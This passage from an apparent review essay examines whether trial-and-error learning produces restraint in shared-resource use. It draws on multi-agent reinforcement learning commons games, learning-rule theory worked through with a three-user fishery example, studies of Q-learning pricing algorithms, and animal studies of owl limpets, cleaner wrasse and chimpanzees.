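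The 2017 agents went through about 600 fresh starts before they recovered. A fishery that takes 10 years to grow back would need about 6,000 years to provide that many, and one that never grows back would allow only one attempt. Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue more broadly, in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, that tests divided into episodes conflict with the aim of building agents that keep learning.

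Resets help, but they also give agents a reason to pick all the remaining apples just before a reset, because an apple still on the tree at the last step is worth nothing to anyone.

Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, ran a similar world for a million steps without a reset, with thousands of agents on a grid of 200 by 400 squares. The agents evolved instead of learning from rewards. They reproduced if they kept their energy up and died if they ran out, and their offspring inherited their neural networks with small mutations. The networks had a memory, so an agent could also adapt during its life.

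Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations. In one of the surviving runs, the population grew until it had almost exhausted the food, and then some agents began to wait beside a patch for it to spread. The researchers tested 50 agents from the end of that run, and nine held back when food was plentiful. A little food also appeared at random, so even a stripped area could recover. Offspring were born next to their parents and inherited the patch, so restraint may have spread because it helped relatives. The study shows that a harvesting population can survive without resets, but in this study natural selection accounted for much of what the 2017 paper attributes to learning.

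For reward learners, the nearest evidence comes from robotics. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) covers eight simulated tasks with an adjustable number of irreversible situations. As that number rises, the performance of robots that learn without resets collapses. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) adds that some tests of supposedly autonomous learning still rely on outside intervention to return the agent to its starting conditions. Neither paper studies a shared resource, which is probably harder because one user can cause a collapse that ends everybody's learning.

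People rarely risk everything on one attempt. A village may ruin one bay and treat the next more carefully, or hear that a fishery down the coast has failed. This supports trial and error as an account of how people learn, but it gives less support to the claim about individual learning. The 2017 agents also had small failures to learn from, since stripping one patch did not destroy the rest of the orchard. During the collapse they suffered such losses in every episode and kept overharvesting, presumably because each of them bore only a small part of the loss. Small failures can show a user what overharvesting does, but they don't give that user a reason to stop while others continue. Independent learners also can't hear about a neighbour's failure.

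The agents also started from nothing. Köster and colleagues note that an agent has to learn to see and move before it can learn to punish, whereas a fisher already has those skills and should need fewer failures. This explains many of the early episodes in the 2017 study, but less of the collapse itself, which began when the agents were already good at harvesting.

### Learning the rule instead of the harvest

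Trial-and-error learning can also shape the rules that users live under. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), whose first author also led the berry study, groups of four people shared a pool of money. Each round, a planner gave out some of the pool, and each player decided how much of their share to return. The returned money grew before it went back in. The game ended if the pool ran out, and players couldn't talk or punish each other. The pool refilled only from what players returned, so the game is at least as much about provision as about appropriation.

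Forty groups played under each of four rules, for up to 40 rounds:

- Under equal shares, 5% of games lasted to the end.
- Under shares in proportion to what each player had last returned, 60% lasted, but never with all four players still taking part. Anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on.
- A half-and-half mixture of those two rules kept 30% of games going, all with four players.
- Under a rule found by reinforcement learning, 65% lasted, more than half of them with all four players. Players took home about 150% more than under the proportional rule, and shared it more equally.

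The learned rule adjusted its generosity to the size of the pool. It often cut off players who returned too little, but soon let them back in. The researchers then wrote a simple version that people could understand. It worked about as well, and players preferred it.

Koster and colleagues recorded several hundred human games, trained neural networks to behave like the players, and let the planner practise on those networks. The planner could deplete simulated pools repeatedly without harming anyone, which is one practical answer to the objection about resets. A village would find this hard to copy because it would need a good model of how its members behave. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) applies the same approach to networks in which every individual is also a local pool and some individuals belong to more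 pools than others.

Brief exclusion followed by readmission resembles the mild, graduated penalties in Ostrom's long-lived communities, and a learning system arrived at it without the players discussing it. But the planner could see what everyone returned and controlled all the money, and the players were people who could work out why their share had shrunk and how to restore it.

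## When simple learning rules lead to restraint in theory

The rebuilt versions of the commons game can't show how much the learning method matters by itself. In a much simpler game, researchers can change the users' learning rule and nothing else. "Trial and error" covers many rules, and in this game some of them lead users to show restraint while others lead them to waste everything the resource could yield.

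Suppose three users share a fishery. In each round, every user chooses an effort *x*. Each unit of effort earns 24 − *X*, where *X* is the total effort of all three, so a user earns *x*(24 − *X*).

| Outcome | Effort per user | Total effort | Earnings per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Nash equilibrium | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| Nothing left to earn | 8 | 24 | 0 |

The group earns *X*(24 − *X*), which is highest when total effort *X* is 12. A single user does best by subtracting the others' effort from 24 and choosing half of what remains. If the other two users put in 12 between them, the best reply is 6, so 6 each is a Nash equilibrium. The game leaves out the resource stock, so each round starts the same regardless of what users did before.

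### Copying the best earner

Suppose three users each start with 4 units of effort, and one then tries 5. Total effort is now 13 and each unit earns 11, so the heavier user gets 55 and the other two get 44 each. If the other two copy the heavier user, all three earn 45, which is less than the 48 they each earned at the start.

The heaviest user earns the most as long as effort earns anything, so copying pushes the group's effort past the Nash equilibrium. If everyone starts at 6 and one user tries 7, that user earns 35, one less than before. But the others' earnings drop to 30, so they copy the change. Effort stops rising at 8 each, because beyond that point it loses money and the heaviest user loses the most.

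Vega-Redondo (1996) showed that when competing firms mimic success and occasionally experiment, the only long-run outcome is that they produce as if none of them could influence the price. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to a class of games that includes common-pool resource games.

The proof holds only if all users have identical costs. In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved that with the slightest difference in costs, every outcome in which all users do the same thing will occur some of the time. Suppose one user saves 0.5 on each unit of effort. When everyone is at 8, this user can drop to 7 and earn 10.5 while the others earn 8, so the others copy the reduction. Yet in Apesteguia and colleagues' experiments with people, the original prediction still described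 the results well. Copying can do better where users gain by coordinating, as Balinese rice farmers do, but where users simply compete for shared fish, it is about the worst rule available.

### Following one's own advantage

Users who know what the others are doing can choose their best reply, but this rule reaches the Nash equilibrium only if the timing is right. If three users start from 4 each and take turns, they choose 8, then 6, then 5, then 6.5, and gradually settle at the equilibrium of 6 each. If all three adjust at once, they jump to 8 each, then back to 4, and keep alternating. Each earns 48 in one round and nothing in the next, an average of 24.

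According to slides on learning published by the research institute Brookings (2016), users who take turns choosing any better reply at random, not necessarily the best one, will reach an equilibrium in every "weakly acyclic" game. In such a game, some series of one-player improvements leads to an equilibrium from any starting point. The fishery is weakly acyclic if users choose among a fixed set of effort levels.

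Real users may not know what the others are doing, or even that there are others. Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, designed a rule that uses only a player's own actions and payoffs. Each player remembers a usual action and the payoff it expects, and has one of four moods:

- A content player mostly repeats its usual action. It occasionally tries another and switches only if that pays more.
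- If its payoff falls although it changed nothing, it becomes watchful and waits a round.
- If its payoff rises although it changed nothing, it becomes hopeful and also waits.
- A watchful player whose payoff stays low becomes discontent. It then picks actions at random until it happens to settle on one.

When all three users are at 4, one who tries 5 earns 55 and stays at 5. The other two see their earnings fall to 44 and stay there, so they start searching too. When everyone is at 6, a user who tries 7 earns 35 and goes back to 6. The others' earnings dip for only one round, and because they wait a round before reacting, they don't start searching. A single lucky experiment is enough to move the group away from an outcome that isn't an equilibrium, but leaving an equilibrium takes at least two experiments close together. Young proved that if experiments are rare enough, players spend nearly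 all their time at a Nash equilibrium.

The theorem requires the game to have at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises and to be "interdependent", meaning that any subset of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it. The fishery is interdependent only if everyone always puts in some effort, because a user who stays at home earns nothing whatever the others do, and so never notices when they change their behaviour.

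Even under these conditions, players don't settle permanently. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) describe their earlier proof that a broad class of deterministic rules, in which players don't use each other's payoffs, cannot guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have exactly one. Young avoids this problem by using randomness and requiring only that players be at equilibrium most of the time.

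Young's theorem predicts a total effort of 18 in the fishery, which is too much fishing. *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010) uses "efficient" to mean only that no other equilibrium is better for everyone. Every equilibrium in the fishery has a total effort of 18, so users who follow Pradelski and Young's rule also overfish.

### Reversing after a loss

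Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Through Trial & Error to Collusion*, studied a cruder rule that does better. Each firm changes its output one step at a time, continuing in the same direction if its profit rises and reversing if its profit falls. The firms don't see their rivals or know how their profit depends on output.

Their market has the same structure as the fishery, with output in place of effort and the price in place of 24 − *X*. If all three users start at 6 and cut back to 5, each one's earnings rise from 36 to 45, so they cut to 4 and earn 48. When they cut again to 3, their earnings fall to 45, so they start increasing instead. After that they move back and forth between 3 and 5, earning 46.5 each on average, close to the group's best of 48 each.

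This works because each user misjudges the effect of its own cut. If one user had cut back alone, from 6 to 5, it would have earned 35 and reversed the cut. When all three cut together, each user's earnings reflect all three cuts, but a user following the rule attributes the whole improvement to its own. A more accurate learner would separate the effect of its own cut from that of the others' cuts and go back to fishing harder.

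Users' efforts tend to converge even if they start far apart. If three users start with efforts of 9, 4 and 4 and each cuts effort by 1 per step, their efforts after two steps are 7, 2 and 2. The heavy user's earnings have risen at both steps, so that user keeps cutting. Each light user's earnings fell from 30 to 26 at the second step, so the light users start raising their effort. The efforts are then 6, 3 and 3, and the gap between heavy and light users has shrunk from 5 to 3.

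Huck and colleagues proved the result for two firms and ran simulations with up to ten. When every firm occasionally moved in a random direction, all the simulations reached a collusive outcome, meaning one where no firm could earn more without another earning less. Without that randomness, about 3% of runs with three firms and 20% with ten got stuck in cycles that were not collusive.

In an earlier experiment with human participants by the same researchers, the rule correctly predicted the direction of 80% of individual changes, but total output was far from the collusive level. They point out that occasional violations by a few people are enough to make the prediction fail.

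More time to learn may help. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues had people play two- and three-seller markets for 1,200 periods, much longer than usual. The players saw each other's quantities and earnings but weren't told how the payoffs worked. Within 50 periods they had competed away nearly all their profit, as theories of imitation predict. After about 100 periods they began to produce less, and output eventually fell below the Nash level. So people can learn restraint through experience, though these players could watch one another.

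### Satisfied by chance

Other learners repeat an action more often when it earns more than their aspiration, the amount they regard as good enough, and less often when it earns less. The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache found in 2002 that pairs of such learners could lock into cooperation. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts replicated and extended their work in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2008).

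In the main example, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Both have an aspiration of 2 and start with a 50% chance of cooperating. If both cooperate in the first round, a fast learner's probability of cooperating rises to 62.5%. If only one defects, both players' probabilities fall to 25%, because the defector earned 4 by defecting and the cooperator earned nothing by cooperating. On average, these adjustments keep the probability of cooperating around 37%. But mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players, so a long enough chance run of mutual cooperation makes further cooperation almost certain.

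How long pairs take to lock into cooperation depends heavily on their learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, nearly all had done so within 512 rounds. At 0.0625, cooperation was still around 37% after 2,097,152 rounds. Slow learners need a much longer unbroken run of cooperation, and a single defection can end it.

Mistakes make cooperation less secure. When Izquierdo and colleagues lowered the aspiration to 0.5, mutual defection also became satisfactory. Pairs that started by cooperating 90% of the time ended in permanent cooperation in about 70% of runs and permanent defection in the rest. Once players occasionally chose the wrong action, only mutual defection was robust. A single mistaken defection breaks up cooperation, while a player who cooperates by mistake among defectors earns nothing and goes back to defecting.

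The theorem covers two players with two actions, but the logic carries over to the fishery. Suppose users choose only between 4 and 6 and want to earn at least 45. The only outcome that satisfies everyone is restraint by all three. If they would settle for 30, every outcome is good enough, and they may lock into overfishing. (This second case is the one Börgers and Sarin analysed, where nothing ever disappoints the learner.)

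It therefore matters where aspirations come from. Dixon (2000) modelled an economy of many separate markets in which firms aspire to the average profit across all of them. Under fairly general assumptions, this pushes the firms in each market towards collusion. Fishers could do the equivalent by comparing their catch with the average at many other lakes and continuing to experiment while theirs is lower. They would need more information than their own rewards provide, but they would not need to bargain.

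### A rule that maximises the group's total

Marden, Young and Pao (2014) went further and designed a payoff-only rule that leads to the highest total payoff for the group. Shah and Marden restate the rule and its theorem in *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026). Players are either content or discontent. A discontent player tries actions at random and settles on one with probability ε^(1 − *u*), where *u* is the payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε is a small number. A content player experiments with probability ε^*c*, where *c* is at least the number of players. If its payoff changes for any reason, it usually becomes discontent.

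The chance that all three users settle at the same moment is the product of their separate chances, which equals ε^(3 − *W*), where *W* is the group's welfare, measured as the sum of the users' payoffs. All three are therefore most likely to stop searching at outcomes with a high *W*, even though no user sees *W*.

In the fishery example, efforts run from 1 to 8, earnings are divided by 120 to fit the scale, and ε is 0.01. If all three users are discontent and choose 4, the chance that they all settle there is about 1 in 4,000. The chance falls to about 1 in 16,000 if they each choose 6, and to one in a million at 8. A content user at 4 who tries 5 and earns 55 accepts the improvement only about 8% of the time, and otherwise becomes discontent. The guarantee depends on this reaction, although people who found a better fishing effort would rarely respond that way.

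The theorem requires an interdependent game and the same rule for every player, and it holds as ε approaches zero. It also covers only the total. Efforts of 8, 2 and 2 also add up to 12, so the rule could equally end there, with earnings of 96, 24 and 24, and the two users earning 24 would be better off at the Nash equilibrium.

The time required is the larger obstacle. With ε at 0.01 and *c* at 3, a content user experiments once in a million rounds. At one round a day, the three users together would experiment about once every 900 years. Setting ε at 0.1 shortens the interval to about a year, but then the users are only twice as likely to settle at 4 each as at 6 each. With twelve users, *c* must be at least 12. The survey *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) describes such rules as "quite close to exhaustive search". Three users with eight possible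 effort levels each have 512 combinations to search, and twelve have almost 69 billion.

Shah and Marden also show that a single player can break the guarantee. If one player acts at random, the others never settle, and every combination occurs equally often in the long run. A stubborn player can do better than a cooperative one. If one user in the fishery always chooses 8, the other two learn to maximise what is left, for instance by choosing 4 each. They then earn 32 each, while the stubborn user earns 64.

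Shah and Marden prove that for any learning rule that uses only payoffs and always maximises the group's total, there is a game in which some player gains by switching to a different rule. A player can, for example, follow the same rule but feed it false payoffs, with a very low value for taking a fair share and a very high one for cheating. The rule then maximises a total that includes these false values.

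### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

The best-known case of learned restraint comes from pricing software. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market, usually with two sellers. Each program learned from its own profit and could see the prices from the previous period. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers made one program undercut the other, the second cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level.

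Sellers who hold back are in much the same position as fishers who hold back. An extra unit on the market lowers the price for every seller, just as extra effort lowers the return for every boat, and undercutting a rival is like fishing harder. The difference is that customers pay higher prices when sellers hold back.

Unlike the agents in the 2017 commons game, these programs remembered the last round, so they could respond when a rival acted greedily. But they needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn how.

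Economists disagree about what such programs have learned. One interpretation is that they discover a threat that makes high prices stable. *Reinforcement learning and collusion* supports this interpretation for one class of learning algorithms. It proves that if behaviour settles, it must settle at an equilibrium of the repeated game, so neither seller could gain by undercutting.

On another reading, the high prices are a by-product of poor learning. Q-learners usually experiment less over time, so two of them may jump to a high price by coincidence and stop experimenting before either finds out that undercutting is profitable. Q-learners that cannot represent a strategy such as tit for tat also cooperate for long stretches in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They rarely try the alternative, so their estimates of it go out of date, and because their errors are correlated, they tend to switch together.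 Similarly, the firms that reversed after a loss did well because they moved in step and misjudged their own influence.

According to *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, researchers still disagree about the conditions under which individual learners come to cooperate. The dispute matters for fisheries because restraint based on a learned threat can survive the arrival of a better learner, while restraint based on an error lasts only until somebody corrects the error.

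### Simple rules for contributing

Some simple rules do not involve searching for a better action. Cavaliere and Poyatos (2013), in *Plasticity facilitates sustainable growth in the commons*, simulated populations of up to 300 agents that met in random groups. Each contributor gave 1 unit to the group. The model multiplied the contributions by *r* and divided the result equally. Agents that earned more were more likely to reproduce, and occasionally an offspring was a cheat that never contributed. Cheats spread, the shared good ran short, and the population shrank or died out.

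Which rule best prevented extinction depended on the setting:

- Always contributing worked if *r* was high and groups were fairly small.
- Contributing at random, at the right rate, worked in a wider range of settings. It slowed the growth of cheats.
- Contributing only when most of the last group had done so was best for small groups with a low *r*.
- Contributing only when hardly anyone else had was best for large groups with a high *r*, though it kept the population permanently small.

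The last two rules require only a rough sense of how much the previous group produced, so very little information can be enough if the rule suits the group. But the agents inherited their rules and could not change them, and part of the recovery came from groups of contributors outgrowing groups of cheats. The model also covers contributing to a resource, not harvesting from one.

### From the proofs to a real fishery

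The proofs about payoff-only rules assume that a given combination of efforts always yields the same payoff, that the payoff arrives immediately, that everyone follows the same rule, and that the game never ends. None of these assumptions fully holds for real resources.

Catches vary with the weather, and under the rule by Marden, Young and Pao, any unexplained change unsettles a content user, whether the weather or a neighbour caused it. Young suggests letting users ignore small changes. His proof then requires that every group of users be able to cause someone outside it a noticeable change, which becomes harder as the number of users grows. In the three-user fishery at its best, one user who fishes 25% harder lowers the others' earnings by about 8%. With 100 users sharing the same total effort, the same increase would lower them by 0.25%, too little to notice in an ordinary year's catch.

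Random search also needs a stock that survives every combination of efforts the users try, which the resets ensured in the commons game.

A learning rule that works well can fail when the effects of effort are delayed. Suppose the return on effort depends on total effort in the *previous* round, as it might if this year's catch determines how many fish there are next year. The best steady outcome is still 4 each. The table shows three users who start at 6 each, cut back together, and reverse direction after a loss.

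| Round | Effort each, no delay | Earnings each | Effort each, one-round delay | Earnings each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 36 | 6 | 36 |
| 1 | 5 | 45 | 5 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 | 48 | 6 | 54 |
| 3 | 3 | 45 | 7 | 42 |
| 4 | 4 | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 45 | 7 | 42 |
| 6 | 4 | 48 | 8 | 24 |
| 7 | 3 | 45 | 7 | 0 |

With the delay, cutting back loses money at first. The benefit arrives a round later, when the users have already gone back to fishing harder, so the rule attributes it to the harder fishing. Effort keeps rising until they earn nothing. Q-learning can in principle handle delay if the learner can observe the state of the stock, but each of the three users still bears only a third of the damage from its own overfishing.

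## Do animals learn to use shared food sustainably?

Restraint in microbes and insects is mostly inherited, so those cases can't show that learning is enough. A stronger case would be an animal whose feeding changes with experience in a way that leaves more of a food that rivals could also take. Owl limpets, cleaner fish and chimpanzees each meet part of this standard. They differ greatly in mental ability, so comparing them gives some idea of whether cleverer animals do better.

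### Limpets that guard a garden

The owl limpet, *Lottia gigantea*, is a sea snail that grazes algae on rocks along the coast of California and northern Mexico. Stimson reported in *Territorial Behavior of the Owl Limpet, Lottia Gigantea* (1970) that each limpet lives on a patch of about 1,000 square centimetres with a film of algae, while the rest of the rock is usually bare. Smaller limpets intrude and graze on these patches until the owner finds them and pushes them out.

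An experiment on a South African limpet suggests that the alga in its garden lasts only if the owner grazes it and keeps other limpets away. Schroeder (2011), in *The Behavioral Ecology and Territoriality of the Owl Limpet, Lottia gigantea*, describes how McQuaid and Froneman removed the owners from their patches. Where non-territorial limpets could get in, they ate the garden alga completely. Where the researchers kept all limpets out, a green seaweed overgrew it.

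Owl limpets can exclude rivals by pushing them off the rock. In *The Role of Dislodgement in the Territorial Ecology of the Owl Limpet*, Kabala, Swinford and colleagues (2020) measured how hard territory owners push and how firmly retreating limpets hold on. The strongest push, 6.7 newtons, was enough to dislodge 20 of the 26 retreating limpets tested. When the researchers dislodged limpets by hand and let the waves take them, about 44% were found alive elsewhere on the shore two weeks later. A push can therefore work much like the beam in the commons game, removing a rival that often survives.

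Shanks (2002), in *Previous agonistic experience determines both foraging behavior and territoriality in the limpet*, tested whether winning or losing encounters with other limpets changes how a limpet grazes. Shanks trained sets of 10 limpets in the laboratory, some to behave as territory holders and some as intruders, using encounters that mimicked natural ones. According to Schroeder, an earlier study by Wright and Shanks staged a win by touching another limpet to the subject's tentacles and then taking it away, as if it had fled. The researchers staged a loss by pushing the subject with the other limpet.

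| | Trained as territory holders | Trained as intruders |
|---|---|---|
| Algal cover left after grazing | 71% | 50% |
| Share of the grazed area visited more than once | 4% | 20% |

The intruders' repeated grazing of the same ground explains only a little of the difference in algal cover. Suppose each pass removes a fixed share of the algae present, and no spot gets more than two passes. Based on the territory holders' figures, one pass would then leave about 72% of the cover. If the intruders had removed the same share per pass as the territory holders, they would have left about 68% after their extra passes. They left 50%, so they must also have removed a larger share on each pass.

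This is the closest animal match to the agent in the commons game that had the only beam and left apples to regrow in its own territory. A limpet that can hold its patch will be there to eat what grows back, but an intruder will soon have to leave, so other animals will eat whatever it spares.

The match is incomplete because Shanks measured how much algae the limpets left but did not measure whether a garden lasted longer under lighter grazing. McQuaid and Froneman's experiment makes this effect likely, but it involved a different species and a different alga.

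### Does winning teach a limpet to graze lightly?

Experience clearly changed the limpets' behaviour, but perhaps not through the kind of learning that Perolat and colleagues describe. Their armed agent learned restraint from its harvests, whereas Shanks trained limpets through encounters with other limpets. A limpet that wins an encounter does not learn from it that algae grow back, and is not rewarded for leaving some uneaten.

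The simplest explanation is that limpets inherit two ways of grazing, and that winning or losing switches them from one to the other. Many animals have inherited responses of this kind, as do the amoebae that adjust their contribution to a stalk. Wright and Shanks also found that the switch works in both directions. Limpets with a history of winning became evasive when made to lose, and limpets with a history of losing became territorial after wins.

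But the limpets might have learned the two patterns earlier in life. Owl limpets can live for many years, and a wild one could have learned that grazing heavily gets it more food when it is about to be chased off. Training would then bring back an old habit. Researchers could separate these explanations by raising limpets without letting them hold or raid a garden before the experiment. If such a limpet grazed lightly right after its first wins, the pattern would probably be inherited. If it grazed heavily at first and eased off only after seeing algae regrow, it would have learned restraint the way the agent did.

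There is better evidence that limpets learn from being excluded. Schroeder kept each limpet alone in an arena of 20 tiles, and after three weeks chose two tiles at the edge of its range. For the next two weeks, whenever the limpet crept onto one of those tiles during the night-time high tide, Schroeder pushed it with another limpet. The two tiles received about 6.9% of the limpets' visits before this training, 3.0% during it and 2.4% in the two weeks after it. The fall from before to after was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). General caution may also explain some of it, because most of the limpets used less of their arenas during the training. Still, by the last two days no limpet entered the two tiles.

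Chapman University's *Ecology of Dislodgement in a Territorial Limpet* also reports that limpets pushed hard by an owner retreat faster in later encounters. This fits Hinsch and Komdeur's model of ownership, in which defence benefits owners partly because thieves learn whom to avoid. So trial and error helps determine which limpet uses which patch. Whether it also produces the owner's restraint is unknown.

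### What a cleaner fish has to learn

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, eats parasites off other reef fish, called clients. Some clients are residents that can reach only one cleaner and wait their turn. Others are visitors that leave for another cleaner if they have to wait. When one of each arrives, the cleaner gets two meals by serving the visitor first, but usually only one if it starts with the resident.

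The laboratory version, called the market task, uses two plates with a piece of food on each. If the fish eats from the "visitor" plate first, it can then eat from the "resident" plate too. If it starts with the resident plate, the experimenter removes the visitor plate. The task tests whether an animal can learn from an effect that arrives one step later, though it isn't a commons, because no rival is after the food. In the simulated fishery, that kind of delay was enough to make the simple rule of reversing after a loss go wrong.

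*Modelling how cleaner fish approach an ephemeral reward task* (Prat, Bshary and Lotem, 2022) compares how increasingly sophisticated learners would perform. The simplest learner links each choice only to the food it brings immediately. Both plates bring one piece, so this learner never develops a preference. A learner that also credits each choice with the next reward does better, because it values starting with the visitor plate at two pieces and starting with the resident plate at one.

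That is enough in the laboratory but not on a reef, where cleaners also meet two visitors or two residents at once. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and arrive in random pairs, and a cleaner that hasn't yet learned anything picks at random. Its choices then bring the following meals:

| Pair | Meals if it starts with a visitor | Meals if it starts with a resident |
|---|---|---|
| One of each | 2 | 1 |
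| Two visitors | 1 | – |
| Two residents | – | 2 |

When a cleaner fish starts with a visitor, the other client is a resident half the time, so it gets 1.5 meals on average. Starting with a resident also brings an average of 1.5 meals. A cleaner that keeps only one running average for each kind of client will therefore find no difference between them. It has to remember what happened with each kind of pair. Quiñones, Leimar and colleagues (2020) reached this conclusion with a learning model in *Reinforcement learning theory reveals the cognitive requirements for solving the cleaner fish market task*. The learner also has to consider later consequences, either by estimating long-term reward or by experiencing a client's departure as a penalty.

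Prat and colleagues went on to ask how a fish could come to represent a pair. In their model, it forms a "chunk", a single memory unit for two events in sequence, once the sequence has occurred more often than

*M* × *P*₁ × *P*₂ + *C* × σ,

where *M* is the number of sequences the fish has observed, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the frequencies of the two events, σ is the standard deviation expected from chance, and *C* is the fish's reluctance to form chunks. If the fish has observed 400 sequences and each event makes up 30% of what it experiences, chance predicts 36 occurrences, with a σ of about 5.7. With *C* at 0, the 37th occurrence is enough to create a chunk, so the fish will fill its memory with coincidences. With *C* at 2, it takes 48. The best setting depends on how many clients of each kind live nearby. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*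 (2025) notes that mammals, birds and insects can all form chunks, and suggests that the harder part is tuning how readily they do so.

Prat and colleagues call this "advanced" associative learning, but for this debate it still counts as trial and error. The agents in the commons game started with a similar ability, because their networks could respond to combinations of things in view and link an action to later rewards.

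Real cleaner fish do learn the market task, and their skill seems to depend on experience. *Cue-based decision rules of cleaner fish in a biological market task* (Wismer, Pinto and colleagues, 2019) reports that adults usually outperform juveniles, and that adults from reefs with many cleaners and clients outperform adults from sparser reefs. Genes are unlikely to explain the difference between reefs, because the main sites were only about 3 km apart and cleaners drift in open water as eggs and larvae before they settle. When the plates differed in size as well as colour and pattern, all the cleaners could solve the task. Those from the sparser reefs relied mainly on size, which works fairly well in the wild because visitors tend to be larger than residents.

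Species considered cleverer than cleaner wrasse often do worse. Chimpanzees, orang-utans and capuchin monkeys did worse than adult cleaners, and pigeons and rats failed at similar tasks, although African grey parrots learned the task quickly. According to *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans* (2012), the procedures differed, since the fish swam to their food and the primates reached for it by hand. The results therefore don't mean that wrasse are more intelligent than chimpanzees. Capuchins later did well when researchers hid the food under cups or put the task on a touch screen, so an animal can have the necessary ability and still fail because it attends to the wrong cue.

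### Two cleaners, one client

Cleaner fish face something closer to a commons when a male and a female clean a client fish together. They prefer the client's mucus to its parasites, but biting off mucus harms the client, which often swims away. Only the cleaner that bites gets the mucus, but both lose the rest of the meal if the client leaves.

This resembles the orchard, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a client still carries 8 parasites, a bite of its mucus is worth 3 parasites, and the client leaves after half of all bites. A lone cleaner that bites gains 3 and loses 4 on average, so it does better to keep eating parasites. If two cleaners would have split the remaining parasites equally, the one that bites gains 3 and loses only 2 on average. Its partner also loses 2, so the pair ends up 1 behind. Sharing a client should therefore make self-interested cleaners cheat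 more.

Bshary, Grutter and colleagues (2008), in *Pairs of cooperating cleaner fish provide better service quality than singletons*, found that cleaner fish cheat their clients less in pairs than alone. They watched 12 pairs in the Red Sea and counted how often clients jolted, a sign that a cleaner has bitten them. Clients jolted less often with a pair than the sum of the two cleaners' separate rates would predict. The researchers then gave 10 captive pairs a plate with fish flakes and prawn. The cleaners preferred prawn, but the experimenter removed the plate as soon as either fish ate any. In pairs, the cleaners ate almost half as much prawn per flake as they did alone. Gingins and Bshary (2015), in *Pairs of cleaner fish prolong interaction duration with client reef fish*, confirmed in the field that cleaners cooperate more in pairs. They temporarily removed one member of each of 11 pairs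 to compare the same fish with and without a partner.

Most of the improvement came from the female, the smaller of the two fish. In paired trials where one fish ate the prawn, it was the male about 70% of the time. Males often chased their partners after the experimenter took the plate away. The typical male did so every time the female had eaten the prawn, but also half the time when he had eaten it himself. So the stronger fish enforces restraint on the weaker one and keeps much of the benefit of cheating. Like the agents that fired the beam, he need not be punishing for the good of the pair.

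Females may adjust their behavior to what the male can see. *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see* (2021) describes an experiment in which the male waited behind either a clear or an opaque partition while the female fed. A female that cheats more when the partition is opaque might be reasoning about what the male knows, or she might have learned that cheating tends to lead to a chase when he is in view.

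Bshary and colleagues' experiment with pairs of cleaner fish is probably the best evidence that animals without language can restrain their use of a shared resource, but it is weaker evidence that they learn to. Before the tests, the researchers taught each fish that eating prawn ended the meal, and the pairs had been living in aquaria for at least 30 days. The fish may have learned restraint from being chased, or may have inherited a tendency to behave better beside a larger partner. The partners are also long-term mates, so each has a stake in the other that fishers sharing a sea may lack. Unlike a fish stock, which can grow back, a client (the fish being cleaned) is a meal that ends early if either partner cheats.

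### Chimpanzees in pairs

In *Chimpanzees overcome the tragedy of the commons with dominance*, Koomen and Herrmann (2018) describe two studies at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. They gave chimpanzees food supplies that would keep coming only if the animals held back.

In the first experiment, mango juice dripped into a transparent cylinder from which chimpanzees could drink through a tube. If they drank the juice below a marked line, a plug opened and the rest drained away. A chimpanzee using its own cylinder had to drink at about half its preferred speed to keep the supply going. Two sharing a cylinder equally would each have to drink at about a quarter of their preferred speed.

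Only three of the 18 chimpanzees that trained alone learned to drink slowly enough to keep the juice from running out. When these three worked side by side in pairs with a cylinder each, at least one partner got all the juice from its cylinder in all 18 sessions. When they shared a cylinder, the supply lasted to the end in only three of 18 sessions. The average time to collapse was 6 minutes 38 seconds with one cylinder and 14 minutes 6 seconds with two. The pairs showed no sign of improving with practice.

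Shared supplies tended to last longer when one partner drank much more than the other, although the link fell just short of statistical significance with so few sessions. In each pair's most successful session, one chimpanzee almost stopped drinking while the other drank at about the rate of the drip.

The second study tested eight pairs of chimpanzees on a simpler task. Every 10 seconds, four pieces of carrot slid down a chute to where both chimpanzees could reach them. The chute rested on a rod baited with eight more pieces. Either chimpanzee could pull the rod and take the bait, but then the chute dropped and the remaining carrots fell out of reach. There were 40 deliveries.

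The chimpanzees' problem is easier than the orchard, where taking an apple benefits the taker whatever the others do. A chimpanzee that gets half of each delivery receives as much as the bait is worth in 40 seconds, and it can still pull the rod at the end. Pulling early benefits it only if its partner is about to pull first, so a selfish chimpanzee that trusted its partner to wait would wait too.

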